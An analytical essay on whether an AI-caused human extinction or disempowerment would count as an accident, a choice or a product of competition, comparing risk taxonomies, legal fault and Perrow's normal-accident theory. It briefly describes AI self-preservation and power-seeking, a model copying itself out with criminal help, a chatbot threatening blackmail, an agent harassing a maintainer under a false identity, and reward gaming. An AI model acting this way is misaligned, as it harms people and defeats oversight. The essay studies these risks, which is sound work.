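# Human extinction or replacement by AI: accident, deliberate choice or result of competition?

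## Extinction, replacement and the three usual explanations

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone, or leave humanity alive but with no say over its own future. Others find this implausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, traces the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Those who take the danger seriously disagree about how it would come about. Some describe an accident, like a reactor meltdown on a larger scale. Some describe a choice, or at least a gamble that developers knowingly take. Others describe a result of competition between companies and states that nobody wants and that no single competitor could prevent by dropping out.

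The disagreement matters because the three explanations call for different responses. More careful engineering can prevent some accidents, but it does little to stop someone who wants to cause harm. Neither careful engineering nor harsh punishment does much to address competition.

### Four terms

Extinction means the death of all humans. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply this definition strictly, so a catastrophe that killed billions would not count if some people survived. This makes it hard to argue that AI would cause extinction, because people live all over the world, depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, and some would adapt. A process that wrecked the world's institutions would still need another way to kill the survivors, such as an engineered pathogen that killed everyone, even on islands and at polar stations.

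Disempowerment is a permanent loss of human control over the future, with or without deaths. If governments, banks and armies handed more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems decided better, elections might continue and people might be healthy and rich. Humanity would still have lost control if nobody could overrule the systems or ever regain the means to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that the loss must be permanent, so it is not disempowerment when people delegate decisions but keep the power to take them back. The related term "loss of control", as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, is slightly wider because it also covers cases where people could regain control at extreme cost. Loss of control may be active, when AI systems work to undermine oversight, or passive, when people come to rely on the systems too heavily to steer them.

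Replacement means that AI systems take humanity's place, whether humans die out or live on without control. For example, AI systems might run the firms, do the research and buy most of what other AI systems produce, until humans have no part in the economy. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, think that natural selection among AI systems could lead to replacement, because it may favour selfish traits in systems that already have large advantages over people. People disagree about whether replacement must be a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki class human extinction as an existential catastrophe because they assume that humanity's prospects would end with the species. They concede that anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would have to revise the classification. Successionists, who hold that it would be good or at least acceptable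 for AI to succeed humanity, think that successors could carry them on.

Misalignment is a possible cause of these outcomes, but it is much more ordinary than any of them. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its developers intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office cleaning robot whose designer rewards it for an environment free of messes. The robot might switch off its own vision so that it never finds any. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts a real case, in which an early version of a leading chatbot told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". No one intended this output, and no one died as a result. Showing that misalignment could end humanity takes much more argument than these two examples provide.

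### Accident, misuse and structure

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made an early attempt to sort the possible causes in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). He classified AI systems by whether they become dangerous before or after deployment, and by whether this happens on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently, meaning that the system changes itself. An example of "on purpose, after deployment" is a hacker who flips a sign in the code of a program for curing cancer, so that it tries to maximise the number of cases. A bug in the source code or a badly chosen goal belongs under "by mistake". The environment category covers unusual cases, such as an AI that astronomers extract from an alien signal, or a cosmic ray that flips one bit in a computer's memory.

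Yampolskiy thought that his colleagues worried too much about poor design and too little about malice, because a person who sets out to build a dangerous system can put every other kind of fault into it. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database of published AI risks, used the grid as the starting point for its own classification of causes.

By contrast, Amodei and colleagues wrote only about design faults. They called these accidents, defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design", and traced them to three sources. The designer may write down the wrong objective, as with the robot that blinds itself. The designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, so that the system has to extrapolate from a few samples. Or the objective may be right and the system may still learn badly, from poor data or in surroundings unlike those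 where it will work. They meant this as practical engineering and set aside scenarios with superintelligent machines as needlessly speculative for that purpose. They also gave a second definition, in which an accident produces "harmful and unexpected results". A harm can be unintended without being unexpected, and people still dispute which of the two the word "accident" requires.

By 2019, AI risks were usually divided into accidents and misuse, in which a person intentionally uses AI to cause harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus attention only on the last step in a causal chain. Analysts of misuse look at the person who misused the technology, while analysts of accidents look at the system that behaved in an unintended way, and perhaps at its engineer. The remedies then target the same step, through ethical guidelines, restrictions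 on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. But the chain often begins much earlier, and a government could intervene at any point along it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the outbreak of the First World War. The European powers planned to mobilise by rail, on schedules that interlocked so tightly that a state had to mobilise quickly and fully or not at all. On a prominent interpretation, this helped to turn a crisis into a general war, although many of the decisions that led to it were defensive and made under uncertainty. The trains ran as intended, and nobody had to misuse them as a terrorist might misuse a chemical. But the railways changed the situation in which ministers and generals had to decide, making it look more dangerous to wait. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. Even if they were not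 decisive, the example requires only that a technology can make a disaster more likely while working exactly as designed, which seems hard to deny.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this third view structural. Structural risk comes from the incentives and environment in which people act. The way to recognise it is to ask whether the danger would have been much smaller if one engineer had been more careful, or one criminal had lacked access. If so, the accident or misuse view is adequate. If the risk would have stayed about the same, it is more useful to study the structure. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which skier set it off. Their main example from AI is nuclear deterrence. If AI lets one state track another's missile submarines, the other may fear that it could no longer strike back after an attack, and in a crisis it may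 escalate first. This could start a war even if neither state used autonomous weapons.

They also apply the idea to a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had turned off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

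The Uber crash is a mixed case by the authors' own test. One engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might well have saved the victim, but the incentives explain why the next team would also be tempted to turn it off. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, concludes that structure is a way of looking at a risk rather than a separate class of risks. The crash can be an accident and also have structural causes, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the danger from AI is "structural". One can still ask how much a change of incentives would reduce a given danger.

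### Four causes, and what happened to "accident"

Hendrycks and colleagues expanded the list to four in 2023. Malicious use, such as terrorism with an AI-designed pathogen, is the intentional cause. The AI race is the environmental or structural cause, because competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them, although this is in nobody's interest. Organizational risks are the accidental cause, with Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as precedents. Rogue AIs are the internal cause. They include systems that pursue a flawed objective to extremes, systems whose goals drift over time, and systems that seek power because it is useful for their other goals.

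These four labels are nearly the same as the columns of Yampolskiy's grid, but they cover different things. "Environment" meant cosmic rays in 2015 and rivalry between firms in 2023. More important, Amodei and colleagues treat a machine that pursues the wrong goal as the central case of an accident, while Hendrycks and colleagues put it under a separate heading and use "accident" for problems such as leaks and lax safety culture.

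Since then, "accident" has been used even less as a main category of risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It limits "misalignment" to harm that an AI system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, in a very broad sense of "knowingly", and uses "mistakes" for harm that the system did not foresee. For example, an AI agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary testing works well when there is no adversary. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists only misuse, misalignment and systemic risk as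 main causes, and treats accidents and races as factors that make every other risk worse.

So the claim that AI might destroy humanity "by accident" could mean that a component fails or that a machine outwits its makers, depending on which classification the speaker is using. Both 2025 papers warn that their categories overlap. In one example from Shah and colleagues, a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company, which involves both misalignment and misuse.

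### Chosen or not, random or directed

Much of the trouble comes from lists that answer several questions at once. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats intent as one of seven dimensions of a risk. Others include whether one agent or many produce the harm and whether the path to it is linear or involves feedback loops. For extinction and replacement, two questions matter most. The first is whether people chose the outcome. The second is whether the outcome was random, meaning that chance settled it, or directed, meaning that some process kept pushing towards it. That process may be a human plan, an AI's pursuit of a goal, or selection among competitors.

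Security engineers have long distinguished random failure from directed failure. Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts "Murphy's computer", on which a program must survive random errors, with "Satan's computer", on which it must survive an intelligent enemy who repeatedly tries to make things fail in the worst way. If three safeguards each fail independently one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million. That estimate no longer holds when an enemy is searching for a way past all three.

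Attributing failure to pure chance is a simplification, even for equipment. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI can learn from past disasters, safety science has moved beyond models that assume random failure, because risk depends on the structure of the whole system. "Random" and "directed" are therefore best treated as the ends of a scale.

| | Random | Directed |
| --- | --- | --- |
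| **Not chosen** | A cascading equipment failure | A power-seeking AI, or market selection |
| **Chosen** | A knowing gamble | Planned succession |

Yampolskiy's cosmic ray example is the clearest case of an outcome that no person or system chose or directed. If a single bit in memory made a system friendly, a stray particle could flip that bit and make the system unfriendly. In a cascading failure, which is a similar but less clear-cut case, one component fails, its load shifts to others, and they fail in turn.

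A power-seeking AI is a different case, although its developers did not choose the outcome either. Such a system would keep looking for ways around any obstacle to gaining resources or staying in operation, because both would help it achieve its goal. Market selection has no goal, but it can exert equally steady pressure if firms that hand more over to AI keep outcompeting those that hand over less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that incremental improvements in AI could in this way lead to a global and permanent loss of human influence, and plausibly to extinction, without any coordinated bid for power by AI systems. All of these are accidents in the sense of being unintended, but only the cascade closely resembles a crash.

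In a knowing gamble, people go ahead despite believing that there is a substantial chance of catastrophe. They accept the risk but do not want the catastrophe, so it is "chosen" only in a weaker sense. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that lawyers rank degrees of fault. The most serious is intent, followed by oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect, and then recklessness, where a person knows that there is some chance of harm, as in a knowing gamble. Below these come negligence, where the person should have known, and accident, where nobody could have expected them to know.

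Planned succession is fully deliberate, because people decide that AI should take humanity's place and work to bring that about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the related possibility that someone directs an AI system to undermine human control because they believe less human control would be good. Misuse counts as a deliberate choice of extinction only when the user wants everyone gone. Such people exist. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured 5,800, wanted to bring about the end of the world, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. If a terrorist released a pathogen to kill the people of one city and it then spread everywhere, the resulting extinction would not have been deliberate.

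A single scenario can also fall into several cells. A developer might put the chance of an AI takeover at one in ten and build the system anyway, treating the catastrophe as a matter of chance. But if the system does turn out to seek power, its actions won't be random, and a safeguard adequate against random failures may be useless against them.

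## What it takes for a catastrophe to be an accident

If a developer knowingly took a one-in-ten risk of an AI takeover and the takeover happened, some people would call it an accident and others would find the word outrageous, even if they agreed on all the facts. "Accident" can mean that nobody intended the harm, that nobody foresaw it, or that nobody is to blame for it. Often one of these is true and another is false. A drunk driver who kills a cyclist did not intend to, but he could have foreseen it and he is to blame. Health officials who run a vaccination campaign may foresee that a few people in a million will react badly, but nobody is to blame when it happens.

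Dictionaries do not settle whether an accident must be unpreventable. Paradies (2010), in *Definition of an Accident*, describes how readers objected when he called the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster an accident, because they thought this implied that nobody could have prevented it. The Merriam-Webster entry he looked up partly supports both views. An accident may be "an unforeseen and unplanned event", or a misfortune "resulting especially from carelessness or ignorance", and people do blame each other for carelessness.

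### The safety engineer's definition

Safety engineers generally define accidents without reference to foresight or blame. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, defines an accident as an "undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss". The loss need not be a death. The designers of a probe to an icy moon counted failing to collect the scientific data and contaminating the moon with microbes from Earth as accidents. The people with a stake in a system first agree on which losses are unacceptable, and the engineers then work backwards to the conditions that could lead to those losses.

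An earlier version, which the computer scientist Peter Ladkin quotes from a 1995 book by Leveson, more explicitly describes an accident as undesired and unplanned "but not necessarily unexpected". This matters in practice because part of an engineer's job is to predict events such as reactor meltdowns. If accidents had to be unexpected, a meltdown that an engineer had predicted would not count as one.

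In later lecture slides, Leveson extends "accident" to cover intentional losses too, such as those from a security breach. A loss then counts as an accident if the people who depend on the system did not want it, even if an attacker did. This definition suits an engineer who has to protect a plant from both leaks and saboteurs. It does not help distinguish accidents from misuse, because a terrorist attack with AI would also count as an accident.

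Official definitions of "accident" vary. In aviation, according to SKYbrary's *Accident*, the term depends on the outcome, for example on whether the operation of an aircraft killed or seriously injured someone. A Canadian definition, in a collection of official terms on a Fraunhofer website, requires an event to be "unintended, unplanned and unexpected". So a reader could reasonably take "AI accident" to mean either a harmful event or an unintended one.

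### The quarrel over "accident" and "misuse"

The AI researcher Krueger (2023) argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that calling a catastrophe an "accident" lets AI developers off too lightly ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly or negligently, without accounting for the harm to everyone else. He thinks this is the default for any technology that can seriously harm outsiders, unless governments regulate it. If a catastrophe follows, he argues, the developers should have known better, and some of them almost certainly did. In his view, neither good intentions nor a failure to predict exactly how the system would go wrong excuses them.

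But Krueger thinks "misuse" is wrong too, because it suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world, and almost nobody does. He thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to the world in return for a large personal benefit. He later explained that he objected mainly to having to choose between the two words, since neither covers this ordinary selfishness. He told one reader that "a known side-effect is not an accident."

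Many readers understood the word "accident" differently than he did. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, associated it with a painfully obvious risk that nobody had mitigated, which he thought was how industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper on misuse, misalignment and mistakes, pointed to the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes within five months. People call these crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them.

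Shah thought that "structural", the word Krueger preferred, excuses people more than "accident" does, because it suggests that the problem lay in the structure and that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still considered "structural" the better description in many cases. He thought that talk of accidents makes people think developers need only be more careful, when their incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. Both worries seem justified, since a company can plead that it made an honest mistake or that competition left it no choice.

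Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, wanted to keep the word "accident" for cases where an AI kills everyone and the people who switched it on didn't want that to happen. He found that newcomers tend to assume such people would want it, however often he tells them otherwise, because a deliberate attack is a familiar idea and a machine that kills everybody against its makers' wishes sounds like science fiction. Calling the unwanted outcome an accident corrects this mistake, and Byrnes did not think that it excuses anyone. If a driver shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and goes through the front door of an IKEA, it is natural to say that he did so accidentally. President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the 1979 partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor, assigned plenty of blame.

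Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, replied that people who work on road safety are dropping the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault. He gave the example of a child who breaks a vase and protests that it was an accident. Byrnes thought the example supported his own view, because the parents would probably answer that the child should have been more careful, which accepts that it was an accident and still blames the child. Both relied on their own sense of what the word means, and nobody in the discussion had evidence about how most people understand it.

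They also disagreed about substance, not only wording. Byrnes's test refers to the people who switched the AI on. Krueger objected that this assumes a single program, which leaves out many of the ways AI could end humanity. Byrnes gave a hard case himself, in which two countries at war both use AI, each system tries to win as its generals want, and between them they kill everyone. He agreed that this is neither misuse nor an accident in his sense, so the two categories do not cover every case. He still thought his test gave a clear answer for a power-seeking AI that kills everyone, because its makers did not want that.

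Rob Bensinger, who also took part, would call a catastrophe an accident even if it happened because someone built an AI to make himself dictator and then lost control of it. The builder had bad intentions, but he didn't intend the catastrophe that resulted, and what he wanted the AI for makes no difference if it never obeys him.

Bensinger objected to the word "accident" because it sounds minor, since people also use it for breaking a plate. But he thought a commenter's alternatives, "recklessness" and "gross negligence", would backfire. A machine-learning researcher who heard about "recklessness risk" might decide the warning is not about him because he does not feel reckless at work. Bensinger also thought the label would draw attention to the psychology of developers and away from the properties of the AI.

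A few months later another forum post, *Proposal* (2023), recommended describing the danger from unaligned AI as an accident risk, like the danger from heavy machinery, which was the opposite of what Krueger wanted. The reasoning was that society handles heavy machinery much better than it handles AI, because a factory owner cannot rely only on good intentions or one expert's brilliant safety plan. Some readers liked the idea but saw problems with it. One pointed out that an accident is normally a departure from some safe default, whereas with AI the bad outcome may be the default. Another thought that a greedy or careless mistake might start the process, but that what followed would be more like a war, because humanity would face an opponent with aims of its own. These objections concern whether the outcome is random or directed, which cannot be settled just by knowing that the developers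 did not want it.

### Degrees of fault

Krueger's post included a slide on how lawyers rank fault. The best-known American ranking is in the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute completed in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. It distinguishes four states of mind, which the table lists with AI examples.

| State of mind | What it requires | An AI example |
| --- | --- | --- |
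| **Purpose** | The person's aim is to cause the harm | A doomsday cult releases an AI in order to kill everyone |
| **Knowledge** | The person is practically certain that the harm will follow | A company is sure that its system will kill everyone, but launches it because it expects a rival to do the same next week |
| **Recklessness** | The person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it | A laboratory sees its model resist shutdown in tests, and deploys it to meet a deadline |
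| **Negligence** | The person is unaware of such a risk, but should have been aware of it | A laboratory never tests whether its model resists shutdown |
| **None of these** | No reasonable person would have noticed the risk, or the risk was worth taking | A cosmic ray flips a bit in a well-protected system |

Recklessness and negligence also require the person to fall far short of how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved, so an ordinary slip counts as neither.

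On this scale, Krueger's remark about known side effects covers both knowledge and recklessness. A developer acts with knowledge if it is practically certain of a side effect, but is reckless at most if it merely sees a chance of one. The selfish trade-offs that worry Krueger are mainly of the second kind. The difference may matter less than it seems, because under the Code a reckless killing, normally manslaughter, becomes murder if the killer showed extreme indifference to the value of human life.

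Recklessness also requires the risk to be unjustifiable. A surgeon who knowingly takes a one-in-ten risk of killing a patient who would otherwise die is not reckless. Calling a developer reckless therefore means claiming both that the developer knew about the risk and that the benefits do not justify it.

Bensinger's worry also applies here, because people can avoid recklessness by not thinking about the danger. A laboratory that publishes an estimate of the risk creates evidence against itself, while one that refuses to estimate it may be guilty only of negligence. In a large company, it may also be unclear whose state of mind counts if the safety team has seen the danger and the chief executive has not.

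### Critch and Russell's decision tree

In *TASRA*, the Berkeley computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023) offer a way of sorting harms that handles groups better. They modelled it on fault trees, diagrams engineers use to try to cover every way a system could fail. Each question divides the remaining cases in two, so every case belongs to some category. They admit that covering every case isn't enough to make a classification useful, since one could also do that by sorting disasters by whether the day of the month was a prime number. A useful classification must also reveal new risks or suggest how to prevent them.

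When an AI technology has harmed a whole society, Critch and Russell ask whether a unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, was primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, they classify the harm as Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. Their real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage. They also imagine a web of automated companies that gradually stops serving humans. They argue that Yampolskiy's grid had no place for such cases because he assumed that a system's creators share one intention.

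In the TASRA taxonomy, a harm is of Type 2, "bigger than expected", if the technology had a unified creator that did not expect it to have a major impact on society. In one of the paper's stories, a company releases a free chatbot that gives advice on personal problems, and more than half of people in their twenties start using it. The bot often suggests getting some distance from sources of stress. This worked well in trials with individual users, but now whole groups of friends get the same advice and leave their jobs or colleges together.

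In Type 3, "worse than expected", the creator expected a major impact but not a substantial risk to society. Critch and Russell describe an email assistant that learns from whether users send the replies it drafts. Users send more drafts when the assistant's explanations make them nervous about the person they are writing to, so it learns to make them nervous, and over some years much of the population becomes distrustful. The company did not design this behaviour and wishes it had also asked users how they felt.

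If the creator did anticipate substantial risk, the next question is whether it intended harm. If it did not, the result is Type 4, willful indifference, where the harm is a side effect of pursuing something else, such as profit or influence. In the example, a company's automated testing shows that the company gains users when its users cause each other problems that only its tools can solve. Some employees complain, and one manages to bring in an outside auditor. But the auditor cannot understand the software and finds no fault, so the company keeps growing and harming its users.

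If the creator did intend harm, the catastrophe is Type 6, state weaponization, if the creator was acting for a state, and Type 5, criminal weaponization, otherwise. The tree is a little awkward for these two types because all its questions are about the technology's creators. A terrorist who turns a delivery drone into a bomb usually didn't create the drone's software, but Critch and Russell use nearly this example for Type 5.

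The tree and the legal scale partly match. Types 5 and 6 involve purpose. In Type 4, the creators knew of the risk, so they were at least reckless unless they had a good enough reason to take it. Types 2 and 3 include both negligent and blameless creators, because Critch and Russell ask what the creators expected, not what they should have expected. Type 1 has no counterpart in the Code, where fault always belongs to someone in particular.

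Neither tool classifies a catastrophe by how the AI behaves. An AI seizing power from its makers would be Type 3 if they had thought it safe and Type 4 if they had seen the danger, even if the AI behaved the same way in both cases.

### A dare, a crash and a laboratory

Byrnes's driver with his eyes shut is the easiest case. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 280 metres in 20 seconds, and every licensed driver knows what could happen in that distance. He does not want to hit anything, but he knows the risk and takes it only to impress his friends, so he is reckless. Nobody would accept the excuse that he had not foreseen hitting an IKEA in particular, even if it were true. Driving into a shop is too small a disaster for the decision tree, but if it were big enough, it would be Type 4, because he expected a substantial risk and intended no harm.

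The Uber crash of 2018 is a harder case because so many people contributed to it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the self-driving car struck and killed a 49-year-old who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The board determined that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone throughout the trip.

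It also listed contributing factors. Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The pedestrian was impaired, and Arizona's transport department had not provided enough oversight. FenderBender's *Uber Driver Found Responsible for Fatal Crash* (2019) reported that the board also found that Uber had made the public less safe by disabling the emergency brake, and that its software could not recognise pedestrians outside crosswalks.

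Nobody intended the death, but Uber must have thought a software failure possible, since it paid someone to sit in the car and watch for one. The operator was negligent if the danger did not occur to her and reckless if it did. The engineers who turned off the brake are harder to classify. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* found it hard to believe that they did not realise this would make the car less safe, and suggested that they had perhaps told themselves it made little difference. The engineers might answer that they were relying on the operator to brake.

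Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), although the police had called the crash "entirely avoidable". The board's chairman described the crash as the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority. Nine months before the board reached its findings, Zwetsloot and Dafoe presented the crash as a product of incentives and did not mention the operator. Their account of the incentives still stands, but the operator was inattentive, and her behaviour could have made the difference even though the crash had strong structural causes.

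The decision tree is meant for harm to a whole society, and one death falls well short of that. Leaving that aside, Uber's self-driving unit was a unified creator and surely hoped for a major impact, so the crash was Type 3 or Type 4, depending on whether the unit expected a substantial risk. That is hard to tell, because a company that does not assess its risks properly may never form a clear expectation. The legal scale is easier to apply here, since failing to assess risks is a familiar kind of negligence.

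The last case is a laboratory that builds an AI despite thinking it has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If the AI did so, this would be an accident by Byrnes's test, because the people who switched it on did not want that outcome, and by Leveson's definition, because accidents need not be unexpected. On the legal scale, the laboratory would not be acting with knowledge, since 10% is far from practical certainty. It would be acting recklessly if the risk is substantial and unjustifiable. The risk is plainly substantial, because with about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of killing everyone means 800 million expected deaths.

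The laboratory would probably try to justify the risk. It could point to the diseases that the AI might cure, or claim that a less careful rival would otherwise build a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone. The second argument works only if the laboratory's project stops the rival from building its system. If both go ahead and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one system kills everyone is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, compared with 20% if only the rival had gone ahead. Unlike the surgeon, whose patient has agreed to the operation, the laboratory would also be putting people at risk without their consent.

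Under the decision tree, the laboratory is clearly Type 4. "Willful indifference" is an odd name for this if the staff worry a great deal and spend a large part of their budget on safety. They would probably not recognise themselves in it, just as Bensinger predicted for "recklessness". But the tree's questions are about what the staff expected and intended, so their anxiety does not change the answers.

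### Unintended, but not unforeseen

In most of the disputed AI scenarios, nobody intends the harm. The exceptions involve people who want everyone dead or who deliberately work for humanity's replacement. The word "accident" is still useful in this sense, because it corrects the assumption that an AI catastrophe needs a villain.

It is now very hard to claim that nobody foresaw the danger of an AI catastrophe. Critch and Russell trace warnings about powerful machines back to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, and through Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener in the mid-twentieth century. In 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and some developers have given their own estimates of the danger. Developers might still fail to foresee exactly how things go wrong. This matters a great deal to engineers,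 who need to know what to fix, but it doesn't excuse a developer who knew of the general danger. Some people who contribute less directly have a better claim to surprise, such as a programmer who publishes a planning algorithm that somebody else builds into a dangerous system years later.

People can be to blame for harm they didn't intend, as the driver and Boeing both show. The claim that nobody is to blame is most plausible where many people each contribute a little. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) go further in *No One to Blame*, arguing that in some arrangements nobody can be held accountable for what an AI does, however hard people try. They used 15 papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals to list 20 conditions that have this effect, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer who maintained a software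 project after its proposed code change was rejected. The agent used a made-up human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it.

The count of 17 comes from the researchers' reading of three public documents, so it is only a rough guide. More importantly, someone can be unaccountable and still be to blame. Nguyen and colleagues define accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain their conduct to others, who can pass judgment and impose consequences. A person who sets up an agent that nobody can trace escapes that relationship, and is arguably more to blame for doing so. Nguyen and colleagues also note that some organisations benefit from such arrangements and keep them in place. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to hold the developers to account, but they would be no less responsible.

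## Accidents in complex systems, and the AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

Most large industrial disasters were accidents. Reactors have melted down and oil rigs have exploded while their operators were trying to keep them running. People who expect an AI catastrophe to be an accident think AI could fail in a similar way once power grids, markets and armies depend on it. This could happen without a malicious user or a machine with goals of its own. The best-developed argument for expecting such failures comes from sociology and predates modern AI.

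### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow began with the accident at Three Mile Island, which he studied for President Carter's commission. On 28 March 1979 the pumps that fed water to the reactor's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left two valves closed after a test, so no water got through. A relief valve opened to release pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Another instrument seemed to show that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and the core partly melted.

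The plant could probably have coped with any one of these small failures alone. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some systems are bound to have accidents in which several small failures combine in ways that nobody planned for and the operators cannot understand in time. By "normal" he meant that the accidents follow from the system's design, so that better parts and more careful staff cannot rule them out. He did not mean that they are frequent.

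Perrow thought this happens when a system has two properties. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not intend and the operators cannot see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that each step quickly triggers the next and nobody can easily pause the process. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a mistake in one department rarely spreads and there is usually time to correct it. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

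Adding safety devices to such a system may not help, because they also add parts that can interact. The builders of the Fermi reactor near Detroit added a piece of metal late in the project as a safety feature. In 1966 it came loose inside the reactor, blocked the flow of coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

Perrow argued that organisation does not solve the problem either. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise when something surprising happens, but tightly coupled systems need everyone to follow fixed procedures immediately, because there is no time for discussion. He doubted that an organisation could do both and concluded that society should give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

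Advanced AI seems to have both of Perrow's properties. Nobody can predict everything a large neural network will do. Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, add complexity when they share software and react to each other's output. They also act much faster than people can follow. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that essential institutions may fail together if they all come to rely on the same models or infrastructure.

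But people can sometimes loosen the coupling. During the flash crash of 2010, an automatic mechanism on a Chicago exchange paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, and the contract's price soon began to recover. So how closely AI fits Perrow's description depends partly on whether people build in such pauses.

### Aircraft carriers and nuclear bombers

In the 1980s a group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that should have had frequent disasters according to Perrow's theory but did not. The group called these high-reliability organisations. Examples included air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, where a young and constantly changing crew lands jets on a moving deck, close to fuel and bombs.

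They found that these organisations put safety ahead of output, trained constantly and had several people check the same things. The organisations also seemed to have escaped Perrow's dilemma. An aircraft carrier has a strict hierarchy, but when the deck is busy, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. In one much-repeated story, a seaman on the *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day his superiors commended him at a ceremony.

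Critics of this research, including Nancy Leveson, have questioned whether aircraft carriers are as tightly coupled as they seem, since a pilot can usually abort a landing and try again. The technology was also well understood and changed slowly. AI developers release new models every few months, so their staff have much less time to learn how each one tends to fail.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The record seemed to support the Berkeley group, because no American nuclear weapon had exploded by accident and no false alarm had started a war. But a clean record could come from luck as well as from good organisation, so Sagan looked for near misses.

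He found many. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired incorrectly and gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

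In another case, a safety measure created a danger. The Air Force kept a bomber in the air near Thule, Greenland, so that if contact with the radar station there was lost, the crew could confirm whether an attack had destroyed it or its communications had failed. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base with four nuclear weapons on board. If a weapon had gone off and destroyed the station, commanders might well have thought a Soviet attack had begun.

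Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow on the whole. He also found that the military learned less from its mistakes than the Berkeley group would expect, because the people involved had reasons to play them down. Something did stop each near miss from becoming a disaster, as the officer's car did in Wisconsin, and a defender of high-reliability theory can point to this. But nobody had planned for the officer to be there, and it is hard to credit an organisation for an improvised response to a fault in its own wiring.

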